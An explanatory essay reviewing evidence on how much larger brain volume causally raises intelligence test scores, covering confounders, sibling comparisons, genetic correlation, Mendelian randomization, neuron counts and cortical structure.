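Controlling for a variable removes bias if the variable influences both brain volume and test scores. If brain volume or ability affects the variable, controlling for it can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Studies of brain volume and intelligence have a clear reason to control for ancestry. If people from some regions had both larger brains and better schools, brain volume could be falsely linked to test scores. For example, without this control, a gene for digesting milk sugar seems to affect how long Europeans stay in education, because both the gene and living conditions differ between regions. Nave and colleagues controlled for 40 summary measures of genetic variation, which tend to track where people's ancestors lived. Brain size can't change a person's ancestry, so this control doesn't remove any of the effects of brain size.

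Nave and colleagues also list socioeconomic status among their controls, but the model that gave 0.19 doesn't include it. In a separate check, they replaced the genetic measures with place of birth and an index of neighbourhood deprivation, and the coefficient was again 0.19. That is reassuring, but the neighbourhood where someone lives at 60 is a rough guide to their childhood, and may partly result from their abilities.

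Whether to control for height is harder to judge. Tall people have larger brains, and good childhood nutrition might make people taller and also raise their scores in ways unrelated to brain size, in which case controlling for height would remove some confounding. In the model with all the controls, taller people did score slightly higher at the same brain volume, with a coefficient of 0.09, which fits this explanation. But height could also reflect some aspect of brain development that volume measures poorly, and then the control would remove part of the real effect. The choice makes little difference here, because controlling for height lowers the brain volume coefficient only from 0.21 to 0.19.

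The case against controlling for education is stronger. Walhovd, Fjell and colleagues (2021), in *Education and Income Show Heterogeneous Relationships to Lifespan Brain and Cognitive Differences*, point out that the space inside the skull stops growing between about age 10 and the middle of adolescence, while people typically continue their education after that. Later schooling therefore can't enlarge the skull, but people who reason well tend to stay in education longer. If a larger brain helps them reason well, some of their extra schooling is a result of brain size.

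The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Across the cohorts that Walhovd and colleagues studied, education correlated 0.37 with general ability. Combining this with the 0.19 and 0.12 from UK Biobank gives the coefficient for volume after controlling for education:

(0.19 − 0.12 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.12²) = 0.15

The control would therefore remove about a fifth of the coefficient. *Brain aging differs with cognitive ability regardless of education*, which covers UK Biobank and other European cohorts, found much the same relationship between ability and the volume of the brain's outer layer with and without this control.

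Parents' education is different because it comes before the child's brain growth and test scores. It could influence both, so it is a reasonable control.

### Ageing brains and young ones

Brain volume and test scores both fall with age, so they would be correlated in a sample aged 44 to 81 even if they had no other connection. Controlling for age removes the average decline, but some people have lost much more tissue than others of the same age. If that loss also lowers their scores, part of the correlation reflects damage rather than how large the brain was when healthy.

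This may explain why the correlation is higher in one group of older people. *Beyond a bigger brain* examines people scanned at about 73, and Cox and colleagues report that volume alone explained about 12% of the variance in g in that group, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. Differences in age can't be responsible, since everyone was born in 1936.

Cox and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation between brain volume and test scores in people over 63 (0.308) than in younger people (0.287), but the difference could be due to chance. Both figures are above the overall correlation of 0.276, probably because the researchers didn't adjust for age within each group. In Nave and colleagues' data, the coefficient was lower in people aged 62 and over, at 0.15. Their volume measure includes the fluid that fills the space left by lost tissue, so shrinkage should hardly affect it.

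Measuring that fluid also helps test whether ageing explains the whole correlation. Nave and colleagues put grey matter, white matter and fluid into one model and found coefficients of 0.13, 0.06 and 0.05 for the reasoning test. Of two people with the same amount of tissue, the one with more fluid has the larger skull and has probably lost more tissue. If shrinkage caused the whole correlation, that person should score lower, but on average they score slightly higher. This suggests that original brain size matters too.

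The results for education support the same conclusion. Fluid had a coefficient of 0.07, about the same as grey matter at 0.06, while white matter's coefficient of 0.03 was too small to distinguish from zero. Most people finish their education decades before a scan at this age, so brain size in youth should matter more for education than the amount of tissue left at the time of the scan.

White matter may still be important, even though grey matter had more weight on the reasoning test. When Cox and colleagues analysed the two separately, grey matter correlated 0.28 with g and healthy white matter 0.25. In a joint model, the coefficients were 0.20 and 0.10. People with more of one tend to have more of the other, so a joint model has to split their shared association with g between the two coefficients.

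*Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance* (Ament, Deajon‐Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of 0.12, which is weaker than the UK Biobank finding but not comparable with it. The study covered 646 people with an average age of 55 from CARDIA, a long-running American study of heart disease risk. The researchers divided each person's brain volume by intracranial volume, so a large brain in a large skull can get the same value as a small brain in a small skull. The 0.12 is therefore based on how full the skull is and can't be used to estimate returns to size. The researchers also controlled for education, which may have lowered the result.

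In CARDIA, people with more brain tissue for their skull size scored higher at 55, so tissue loss may already contribute to the correlation between brain volume and test scores in middle age. The data also suggest that smoking might harm both brain tissue and test performance. Participants with more cotinine (a sign of nicotine exposure) in their blood at about age 32 had less brain tissue for their skull size 23 years later, and lower test scores.

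Children and young adults provide a better check, because the tissue losses of old age can't explain a correlation in them. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study recruited more than 10,000 Americans aged 9 and 10. Walhovd and colleagues combined data from 9,049 scanned ABCD children and 538 Americans aged 22 to 37 from another project, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between intracranial volume and general ability in the two groups. Across all 11 American and European cohorts with the necessary data, the average was 0.17.

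The ABCD children come from more varied backgrounds than UK Biobank's volunteers, and the 0.22 is adjusted only for age and sex. Controlling for reported ethnicity lowered the correlation between parents' education and children's ability from 0.45 to 0.33, so differences in background probably also account for some of the link between brain volume and ability.

In *Cognitive ability in childhood predicts adolescent structural and functional brain development*, Thomson, Shaw and Rakesh (2026) followed 10,495 of the ABCD children through up to four scans, the last at about age 16. Children with higher initial fluid cognition scores had a larger volume of cortex, the brain's outer layer, at every scan, even after adjustment for family income. They also lost cortical volume slightly faster during adolescence, but this difference disappeared in models that allowed development to follow a curve.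 Some loss of volume is normal while growing up, so it isn't always a sign of damage.

### Healthy volunteers

People who volunteer for UK Biobank tend to be better off than the general public, and those who come for a brain scan live in less deprived areas than the other volunteers. This probably narrows the range of test scores. If the SD of IQ among the scanned volunteers were 13 points instead of 15, correcting for this with Thorndike's formula would raise the correlation from 0.276 to 0.31.

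Selecting people with higher scores flattens the slope as well as lowering the correlation. If people with low scores rarely volunteer, the volunteers with small brains will mostly be those who score well for their brain size, so the gap in scores between people with small and large brains will look narrower than it is in the population.

Cox and colleagues also excluded people who reported neurological or neurodegenerative conditions. Such conditions can both shrink the brain and lower test scores, so excluding these people may lower the correlation. The exclusion improves the estimate of returns to size, because the harm a disease does to brain tissue is a poor guide to what a larger healthy brain would add.

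## Sibling comparisons and genetic studies: does larger volume raise scores?

UK Biobank's researchers could adjust only for influences that someone had recorded, and few people in their sixties have good records of their childhood. A child who eats badly may grow a smaller brain and may also do worse on tests for reasons unrelated to brain size, such as missing school. A serious infection in infancy could have both effects. Well-off parents can protect their children from hunger and some illnesses, and also pay for better schools. All these influences could contribute to the correlation.

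Parents' choice of partners could also create the link between brain volume and test scores. Suppose people with high IQs tended to marry people with large heads. Their children would inherit genes for both, and after some generations the two traits would go together in the population even though neither affected the other. Geneticists call this cross-assortative mating. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, a review by Lee and Morris (2025), gives height as a real example. People with higher IQs tend to prefer taller partners, so genes that raise IQ and genes that increase height end up in the same people.

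### What siblings share

Full siblings share parents and ancestry, and usually a home and diet. If the sibling with the larger brain also tends to score higher, none of these can be the reason, and neither can mating patterns. A parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so a child who inherits the brain-enlarging version of one gene is no more likely than a brother or sister to inherit the score-raising version of a distant gene.

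Some well-known correlations almost vanish when siblings are compared. Teenagers with higher cognitive ability have, on average, a lower body mass index as adults. But *The association between cognitive ability and body mass index*, which used sibling data from four long-running studies, found only small differences within families, with confidence intervals that included zero. Most of the correlation seems to come from something siblings share, perhaps their parents' social position.

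Siblings still differ in ways that could link brain volume to test scores without volume being the cause. One may have lacked oxygen at birth or had meningitis as a baby, which could reduce both brain volume and ability. A gene might also affect brain size and ability by separate routes, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, it might increase the number of cells and improve the connections between them. A child who inherited it would have a larger brain and a higher score than a sibling without it, even if the extra size had no effect on ability.

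Measurement error also weakens correlations more in sibling comparisons. Siblings resemble each other, so the true differences between them are smaller than those between strangers, while the random errors are just as large. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.90 in the general population and siblings' scores correlate at 0.45. The reliability of the differences between siblings is then (0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.82. An uncorrected correlation within families will therefore tend to be lower than one across the population, even if the underlying relationship is the same.

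### A null result and two larger samples

Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, scanned 36 pairs of siblings and gave them a varied set of tests. Brain volume correlated 0.45 with g across individuals, but the correlations between brain measurements and g within pairs were essentially zero. The volume of the prefrontal region, behind the forehead, did correlate moderately within pairs with scores on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The researchers concluded that nongenetic influences contribute to the correlation usually found across individuals and that the direct effect of brain size might be quite small.

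The sample was too small to establish that the correlation within families is small. With 36 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from −0.33 to 0.33. That excludes the average of about 0.4 that Schoenemann and colleagues took from earlier scan studies, and Gignac and Bates's estimate of 0.40 for the general population, but it includes every other general-population estimate still taken seriously. If the true correlation within families were 0.18, a study of this size would have only about an 18% chance of a statistically significant result. Even at 0.30, the chance would be 43%. The team would have needed about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18.

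Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, had much more data. They used scans from the Human Connectome Project, which recruited young American adults, many of them twins. *Human Connectome Project* (2021), a summary of the project's brain volumes, lists 1,103 people with an average age of 29, too young for the tissue loss of later life to matter much. The sample includes 153 pairs of identical twins, 86 pairs of fraternal twins, and several hundred other siblings. Without the 81 people who have no relatives in the sample, 1,022 remain, the same number that Lee and colleagues analysed.

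The sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation within families of 0.18 after a correction for measurement error. Lee and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 2,698 people from a Minnesota study of twins and families, using head circumference instead of scans, and found a corrected correlation of 0.19. Either result would be very unlikely if size and scores were unrelated within families (p < 0.001).

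| Sample | Size measured by | Correlation within families | Approximate 95% interval | Correlation across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenemann and colleagues, 36 pairs | Scan | About 0 | −0.33 to 0.33 | 0.45 in the same sample |
| Human Connectome Project, 1,022 people | Scan | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.30 in meta-analyses |
| Minnesota, 2,698 people | Head circumference | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.19 in a meta-analysis |

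The intervals for the larger samples are rough. A family with three siblings in the sample provides only two independent comparisons, so 1,022 people provide about 640 comparisons. The interval for Minnesota assumes that everyone belonged to a pair. Both intervals include some allowance for the correction for measurement error.

The null result from 2000 is quite consistent with a true correlation of 0.18, so it is weak evidence against an effect of brain size, and the newer samples outweigh it. But the newer samples don't show how much of the population correlation is due to family background, because the correlations in the last two rows of the table come from different people and tests. The head circumference results show no sign of a drop within families, but the population figure of 0.19 comes from an older meta-analysis and would be higher if corrected for measurement error.

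### From a sibling correlation to a slope

A correlation of 0.18 within families means that a difference of one SD in volume between siblings goes with 0.18 SDs of score, where both SDs describe the spread within families. Those SDs are smaller than the population's. If t is the correlation between siblings on a trait, the spread within families is √(1 − t) times the spread in the population, so:

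slope in population SDs = 0.18 × √(1 − t for scores) / √(1 − t for volume)

Genetic differences account for most of the variation in brain volume. *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* describes a Dutch study of 258 people that put the share at 90%. Ordinary siblings share about half of the relevant genetic differences, so their brain volumes should correlate at about 0.45. If their IQs correlate between 0.4 and 0.5, the slope is between 0.17 and 0.19 SDs of score per SD of volume. The adjustments for volume and score nearly cancel out because siblings are about equally alike in both.

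With the 9.5% spread of brain volumes in UK Biobank, a slope of 0.18 gives about 20 IQ points per doubling of volume, compared with 33 for a population correlation of 0.30.

### Genetic correlation

Geneticists can also look for a causal link in unrelated people, by examining the genetic variants that affect each trait. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they test millions of places in the genome where people's DNA differs. At each place, they check whether people with one version have, for example, slightly larger brains than people with the other. Almost all of these effects are tiny, so the studies need very large samples.

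A genetic correlation measures whether the variants that increase one trait also tend to increase the other. It equals 1 if the genetic influences on the two traits are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Lee and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41 between intracranial volume and years of education, using a genome-wide association study of head size in about 10,000 people.

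In *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) later combined scans of 17,062 UK Biobank volunteers with published results on intracranial volume and head circumference, for a total of 47,316 people. They compared the results with a GWAS of intelligence in 269,867 people and found a genetic correlation of 0.24. In a separate comparison with 25 traits, they found correlations of 0.21 for intelligence and 0.22 for education, the latter about half the earlier estimate of 0.41. They adjusted for height and, in the UK Biobank data, for neighbourhood deprivation, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could be chance, because the earlier estimate relied on a small GWAS.

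The overlap also appears in American children in the ABCD study. Those with more of the variants linked to cognitive performance had larger brains and skulls, according to *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment*.

Squaring the genetic correlation gives the share of genetic variance in intelligence that is tied to genetic variance in brain size. That share is about 6% for a correlation of 0.24 and 17% for 0.41, so most of the genetic influence on intelligence must act through something other than overall size. Lee and Morris report that the variants most strongly linked to IQ tend to lie in regions of the genome that regulate nervous system development and the structure of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Rare harmful mutations may add differences unrelated to size.

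A low genetic correlation doesn't mean that size has a weak effect, for the same reason that a low ordinary correlation doesn't. To estimate the effect, suppose for a moment that the genetic correlation exists only because size affects intelligence. Then:

effect in SDs of score per SD of volume = genetic correlation × √(heritability of intelligence / heritability of volume)

Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, put the heritability of cognitive ability at 50 to 80%. With a heritability of 90% for volume and a genetic correlation of 0.24, the effect of volume on test scores is between 0.18 and 0.23. The slope can therefore be at least as steep as the one among siblings, even though the genetic correlation leaves 94% of the genetic variance in intelligence unexplained.

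The calculation could be too generous, because family background also affects genetic studies of unrelated people. Parents who pass on variants linked to high scores may also provide a better education. Lee and Morris cite a large study in which a genetic score's effect on IQ fell to about 80% of its original size once researchers accounted for the parents' genes. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, comparing siblings from 392 families roughly halved the effect on one measure of IQ. Cross-assortative mating can also inflate a genetic correlation, although the sibling results show that it can't fully explain the link with brain size.

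### Which trait affects the other

If larger brains raise intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should raise intelligence a little, unless it also does some harm. But variants that raise intelligence needn't enlarge the brain, because they can work in other ways. Jansen and colleagues found a pattern like this. For all 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume, the version associated with a larger brain was also associated with higher intelligence. The same was true of only 151 (62%) of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence.

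Lee and Morris present this contrast as evidence that the effect runs from brain size to intelligence. But the difference in sample size alone could produce much of the contrast. The intelligence GWAS had 5.7 times as many people as the brain volume GWAS, so its random errors were about 2.4 times smaller. Researchers could determine the direction of a small effect on intelligence quite reliably, but random error often hid a small effect on brain volume.

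An example in which each trait affects the other equally, with a coefficient of 0.15, shows how much this matters. A typical variant in these lists has an effect about six times its standard error. For a brain volume variant, the expected effect on intelligence is 6 × 0.15 × 2.4, or about 2.2 standard errors, so the estimate would have the right sign about 98% of the time. For an intelligence variant, the expected effect on volume is 6 × 0.15 / 2.4, or about 0.4 standard errors, so the estimate would have the right sign about 65% of the time. These rates are close to the 100% and 62% that Jansen and colleagues found, even though the example assumes equal effects in both directions.

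Lee and Morris say that the perfect agreement weakens when geneticists add variants from larger studies of brain size. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. This may not matter much for predictions about larger brains of the same design, because those brains would have more neurons too.

Lee and colleagues used a method that draws on weak genetic variants as well as strong ones, and estimated a "genetic causality proportion" of 0.72 for intracranial volume and education. For an effect of volume on education, the scale runs from 0, when the genetic overlap is equally consistent with either trait as the cause, to 1, when every genetic influence on volume carries over to education in proportion. The estimate is better evidence of direction than a count of matching signs, but it measures how one-sided the overlap is, so it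 doesn't mean that 72% of the slope is causal.

### Mendelian randomization

Geneticists can also use variants as natural experiments, a method called Mendelian randomization. People receive a random selection of their parents' variants at conception, somewhat as patients in a trial receive a drug or a placebo at random. If people with variants for larger brains score higher, and the variants affect scores only by enlarging the brain, then larger brains must raise scores.

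To estimate the effect of brain volume on scores, researchers divide a genetic variant's effect on scores by its effect on volume. If a variant enlarges the brain by 0.05 SDs and raises scores by 0.0075 SDs, the estimate is 0.0075 / 0.05, or 0.15 SDs of score per SD of volume. Researchers then average the estimates from many variants. To test for an effect in the other direction, they start with variants linked to intelligence and divide the effect on brain size by the effect on scores.

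*The causal effect of smoking on psychiatric disorders* sets out the assumptions. Each variant must be linked to the supposed cause, be unrelated to confounding influences in the population, such as differences in ancestry, and affect the outcome only through that cause. Geneticists can check the link directly, but the other two assumptions only partly.

*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most recent results, and measures size by cortical surface area. The estimates below are in SDs of the outcome per SD of the supposed cause, with 95% confidence intervals.

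| Study | Measure of size | Effect of size on ability | Effect of ability on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Brain volume, skull volume and head circumference combined | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) |
| Korologou-Linden and colleagues | Intracranial volume | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) in children |
| Chou and colleagues | Surface area of the cortex | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.18) | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.49) |

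The estimated effects of size on ability are close to the sibling slope of 0.18. The estimates in the last column are harder to believe. The space inside the skull stops growing by mid-adolescence, so ability could enlarge it only during childhood. Perhaps bright children seek out activities that encourage brain growth, but an effect of 0.40 would be nearly twice the estimated effect of intracranial volume on ability.

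Korologou-Linden and colleagues found a likely reason for these large reverse effects. In several age groups, the variants they had chosen for their link to cognitive ability explained more of the variation in intracranial volume and surface area than in ability. Some of these variants may affect size first and ability only as a result, which would make them unsuitable for testing an effect of ability on size. When the team removed the variants that seemed to affect size first, the associations weakened. For surface area in people aged 45 to 60, the estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.18. Removing variants because they have large effects on size will tend to lower the estimate even if the reverse effect is real, so the true figure may be higher.

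Pleiotropy can also distort estimates of how size affects ability. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a third of the variant's effect on scores came from better synapses and two thirds from the larger brain. The true effect of size would be 0.10, but the calculation would still give 0.15. Using many variants helps if their side effects are as likely to be harmful as helpful, because the errors then average out. It doesn't help if variants that enlarge the brain usually improve it in other ways too.

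A gene may well affect brain volume and intelligence separately, which is called pleiotropy. Jansen and colleagues identified 92 genes linked to both traits. These mainly affect the signals that control cell growth, and such a gene could easily affect both the number of cells and how they work. The researchers warned that their estimates hold only if there is no pleiotropy, and concluded that the nature of the genetic overlap remains largely unresolved.

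Whole-body growth is a less likely explanation. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that infants with variants for larger heads later scored higher on intelligence tests, while variants for heavier or longer babies showed no clear effect. If genes for general growth were raising test scores, birth weight and length should also have been linked to scores. Genes that affect only the brain could still have several effects within it.

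### The causal share

The sibling comparison and the genetic methods give similar estimates, between about 0.13 and 0.23 SDs of score per SD of brain size. Their agreement makes family background and parents' choice of partner poor explanations for the whole slope. It is much weaker evidence against pleiotropy, because a gene that enlarges the brain and separately improves its function would raise all of these estimates.

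If the population correlation for well-measured intelligence is 0.30, the sibling slope of 0.18 is 60% of it, and the slope's confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.26 is 33% to 87%. Using a population correlation of 0.24 would raise the share to 75%, but the 0.24 comes partly from short, unreliable tests, whereas Lee and colleagues corrected their sibling slope for measurement error. The Mendelian randomization estimates for volume, 0.15 and 0.22, are 50% and 73% of 0.30. These estimates may be slightly low because the large intelligence GWAS also relied partly on short tests.

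Allowing for pleiotropy, and for accidents and illnesses that affect only one sibling, should bring the share down from 60%, but nobody has measured by how much. About half of the slope seems a reasonable estimate of the causal part, though anything from a quarter to three quarters is plausible. Half of the slope is about 16 IQ points per doubling of brain volume, and the wider range is 8 to 25 points.

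## What volume leaves out: neurons, cortical surface and wiring

The estimate of 16 IQ points is for a doubling of volume, but volume may not be the kind of size that matters. A brain scan doesn't show how many neurons (the cells that carry the brain's signals) or synapses (the connections between them) a brain has, and two brains with the same volume could differ a good deal in both. According to BioNumbers' *Neuronal density in the neocortex*, a cubic centimetre of human neocortex, which is nearly all of the brain's folded outer layer, contains about 44 million neurons. A one-millimetre cube of neocortex in a UK Biobank scan therefore covers about 44,000 neurons but is recorded as a single brightness value. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, or several thousand per neuron.

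### Counting neurons after death

Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, examined 94 brains from the general Danish population. They set the hemispheres in agar, sliced them every 7 mm, and calculated the volume of the cortex by multiplying its total area on the slices by that distance. They then counted neurons under a microscope in small samples of known volume, using a technique that gives large and small cells the same chance of inclusion. To estimate the total, they multiplied the density of neurons by the volume of the cortex. Men's frontal lobes, for example, averaged 213 cubic centimetres, with 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre, or about 7.8 billion neurons.

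Neuron totals for the whole neocortex ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion among 94 people, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014), a review from the same laboratory. That range suggests an SD of about 16%, compared with 9.5% for brain volume in UK Biobank. Sex and age account for some of the spread, and counting errors probably account for some more.

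Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used a different method to count neurons in 43 brains from cognitively healthy Brazilians. They dissolved the cortex into a liquid in which only the cell nuclei remained intact, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted them in samples of the liquid. They found an average of 10.2 billion neurons, about half the Danish figure. They left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, but that is too small to explain the gap. As with scans, a uniform overcount wouldn't affect the percentage spread. The Brazilian counts had an SD of 17%, close to the Danish estimate.

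Neuron counts are only loosely related to brain size. Rushton and Ankney (2009), in *Whole Brain Size and General Mental Ability*, give a correlation of 0.56 for the Danish brains and 0.48 for 81 brains in an earlier study by Haug. These figures are second-hand and come from authors best known for their claims about race and intelligence, so they need checking against other data. In the Brazilian data, the SD was 23% for the weight of the cortex, 21% for the number of neurons per gram and 17% for the total number of neurons. Since the total is weight times density, these figures imply that cortical weight and neuron number correlate at about 0.5, and that heavier cortices tend to have fewer neurons per gram.

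The relationship is similarly loose within a single species. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) found a rank correlation of 0.41 between the weight of the cortex and its number of neurons in 19 male mice. Mice with more neurons tended to have smaller cells, so the extra neurons didn't reliably make the brain larger. In chickens, the results in *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions* correspond to correlations between 0.43 and 0.64, depending on the part of the brain.

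### Returns to neurons

Suppose ability depends on the number of neurons, and volume is linked to ability only because larger brains tend to have more neurons. Volume is then a noisy proxy for neuron number, and using it weakens the correlation with scores, just as using an unreliable test does. If volume correlates 0.30 with scores and 0.56 with neuron number, neuron number must correlate 0.30/0.56, or 0.54, with scores. It would explain 29% of the variance in scores, compared with 9% for volume.

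The gain per doubling rises much less, because neuron number varies more between people than volume does. Using the Danish spread, for which the SD of log neuron number is about 0.156, the slope formula gives:

0.54 × 0.693 / 0.156 = 2.4 SDs

The estimate is 36 IQ points per doubling of neurons, compared with 33 per doubling of volume. The two figures are close because, in the Danish data, a brain 10% larger than average has about 9% more neurons.

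Haug's data imply a bigger difference. The line fitted to them predicts 11.6 billion neurons for a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres and 15.8 billion for one of 1,700. A brain 70% larger would then have only 36% more neurons, and each doubling of neurons would correspond to about 56 points. If only half the slope is causal, the two estimates fall to 18 and 28 points.

No study has yet measured neuron counts and test scores in the same large sample. Danish researchers did so on a small scale, by counting neurons in the brains of 50 men who had taken an intelligence test earlier in life. IQ didn't correlate with the number of neurons in the neocortex, and it correlated only weakly with brain weight. Although the Danish study checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, Astral Codex Ten's essay on neuron count says that, as far as its author knows, nobody has.

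With 50 men, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from −0.28 to 0.28. The result is therefore compatible with the meta-analytic average of 0.24 for brain volume, but harder to reconcile with 0.54. Errors in the counts would lower the expected correlation, but it would still be above 0.4 if the counts had a reliability of 0.80. This is evidence against the idea that larger brains go with higher scores only because they have more neurons in the neocortex. However, it comes from only one small sample, in which even brain weight was a weak predictor.

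The connections between neurons may matter more for intelligence than the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Christopher von Bartheld suggested in The Psychologist that the crucial quantity might be the number of synapses or circuits. If so, comparisons between brains and AI models should use the number of synapses. Most of a model's parameters set the strength of a connection, so they resemble synapses more than neurons.

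### The area and thickness of the cortex

Researchers can't count neurons from a scan, but they can tell whether a cortex is large because it covers a wide area or because it is thick. The cortex is a folded sheet, and its volume is roughly its area multiplied by its thickness. *Brain maps of general cognitive function* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) combined data from UK Biobank and two Scottish studies, for a total of 38,379 adults. Each study had given its participants between five and 13 cognitive tests, from which the researchers estimated g. They adjusted for age, sex and head position in the scanner. Each additional SD of cortical volume was associated with a g score 0.178 SDs higher, compared with 0.154 for surface area and 0.073 for average thickness. The thickness result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

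The figure for volume is well below the 0.276 that Cox and colleagues found for the whole brain, probably because Moodie and colleagues calculated a g score for each person. Such scores retain some of the measurement error that Cox and colleagues' latent factor excludes.

The area and thickness of the cortex develop in different ways. Early in pregnancy, founder cells line the fluid-filled cavities of the fetal brain, and each one divides into two more founder cells. Later, as Walløe and colleagues describe, founder cells begin to produce neurons, which travel outwards and settle in layers, with later arrivals above earlier ones. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that the neurons from each founder cell form a column, an idea known as the radial unit hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the number of founder cells determines the area of the cortex, and the number of neurons each one produces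 affects its thickness. One more round of doubling before the founder cells begin to produce neurons would give roughly twice the area at the same thickness.

Cortical surface area and thickness are nearly independent in adults. Chou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.1 between them in 11,289 UK Biobank volunteers. Total surface area explained 2.7% of the variance in scores on the two-minute reasoning test, while average thickness was only faintly associated with them. The genetic analysis suggested that a larger area raises intelligence. It showed no effect for any measure of thickness, although the data for some regions were too sparse for a good test.

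The same study is evidence that the overall size of the sheet matters more than the size of any one region. Chou and colleagues divided the cortex into 12 regions, and people with a larger area in any of them tended to score higher. The association was strongest for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is towards the front of the brain and is used for planning and holding information in mind. Its area explained 2.8% of the variance in scores, hardly more than total area did. People with one SD more area in this region got 0.35 more answers right out of 13 on average, but only 0.07 more once the researchers had adjusted for total area.

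Cortical thickness varies even less between people than brain volume does, so the correlations don't by themselves show that a thicker cortex adds little to ability. In Chou and colleagues' sample, the average thickness was 2.41 mm, with an SD of 0.10 mm. The last column of this table uses the slope formula to compare equal percentage increases, applying the spreads from that sample to both studies.

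| Measure | Study | Spread between people | SDs of score per SD | IQ points per 10% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | Moodie and colleagues | 9.4% | 0.154 | 2.3 |
| Surface area | Chou and colleagues | 9.4% | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| Thickness | Moodie and colleagues | 4.1% | 0.073 | 2.5 |
| Thickness | Chou and colleagues | 4.1% | 0.03 | 1.0 |

In the larger study, a 10% increase in thickness is associated with about as many points as a 10% increase in area, even though thickness correlates less than half as strongly with g. The estimate for thickness is very uncertain, ranging from almost zero to 5 points. Measurement error probably lowers the estimate, since a sheet 2.4 mm thick is hard to measure in a scan made up of cubes a millimetre wide. Averaging also hides differences between regions. Moodie and colleagues found that people with higher g tended to have a thicker cortex near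 the front tip of the temporal lobe but a thinner one in some regions along the midline of the brain.

### Dendrites and connections

A brain can also be larger because its neurons are larger. Much of the cortex consists of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive most of their signals. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) studied living tissue from people having surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. The tissue was apparently healthy temporal cortex that surgeons had to remove to reach the diseased tissue underneath. The researchers filled neurons in this cortex with dye and traced their dendrites in three dimensions.

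The 72 traced neurons came from 25 patients, usually only two or three from each. Patients with longer dendrites tended to have higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.51. Among 20 of the patients, longer dendrites also went with a thicker temporal cortex, with a correlation of 0.50. Computer simulations suggested a reason longer dendrites might help. Model neurons with the largest dendrites could time their signals to follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while the smaller ones failed at about 200.

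The 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from 0.14 to 0.75, and first studies of this size tend to overstate effects. The patients' illnesses might have affected both their neurons and their scores, although Goriounova and colleagues found no link between disease history and either.

If the finding holds, larger brains may also be better built, and the slope for volume would then overstate the return to size alone. Suppose that one feature of build, such as dendrite length, correlates 0.3 with brain volume, and that each SD of it raises scores by 0.4 SDs at any given volume. It would contribute 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, to the correlation between volume and scores. If that correlation is 0.30, only 0.18 would be left for size, and the gain per doubling would fall from 33 points to 20. Adding more ordinary neurons would bring only the smaller gain. Using volume as a proxy for neuron number has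 the opposite effect, understating the return to size, and both errors could be present at once.

Scans of the brain's wiring allow a partial check. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, mapped connections among 85 brain regions in 38,824 people, mostly from UK Biobank. They used diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace likely paths, called streamlines, between regions. The number of streamlines is an index of how much wiring a brain has, though not a count of its fibres. Two other measures reflect the condition of the wiring. Fractional anisotropy is higher when water moves mainly in one direction, as it does in well-organised fibres, and mean diffusivity is lower when the tissue is intact.

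The number of streamlines correlated 0.80 with total brain volume, so it is largely another measure of size. Network measures based on it typically had an association of 0.18 with g. In separate regions, the average association fell from 0.10 to 0.03 when the researchers adjusted streamline counts for regional volume. They suggest that much of the original association reflects a real advantage of larger brains, which have room for more wiring.

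The condition of the wiring also predicted g, with a typical association of 0.13 for fractional anisotropy and −0.08 for mean diffusivity. But neither measure's correlation with brain volume exceeded 0.10 in either direction. By the same multiplication as before, fractional anisotropy would contribute at most 0.10 × 0.13, or about 0.01, to the correlation between volume and g. Better fibre condition therefore doesn't seem to explain why people with larger brains score higher.

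This is useful evidence against one way that better construction could inflate the slope. But diffusion scans average over thousands of fibres, so they can't show whether larger brains also have longer dendrites or more synapses per neuron, and a sample of 25 surgical patients is too small to settle the question.

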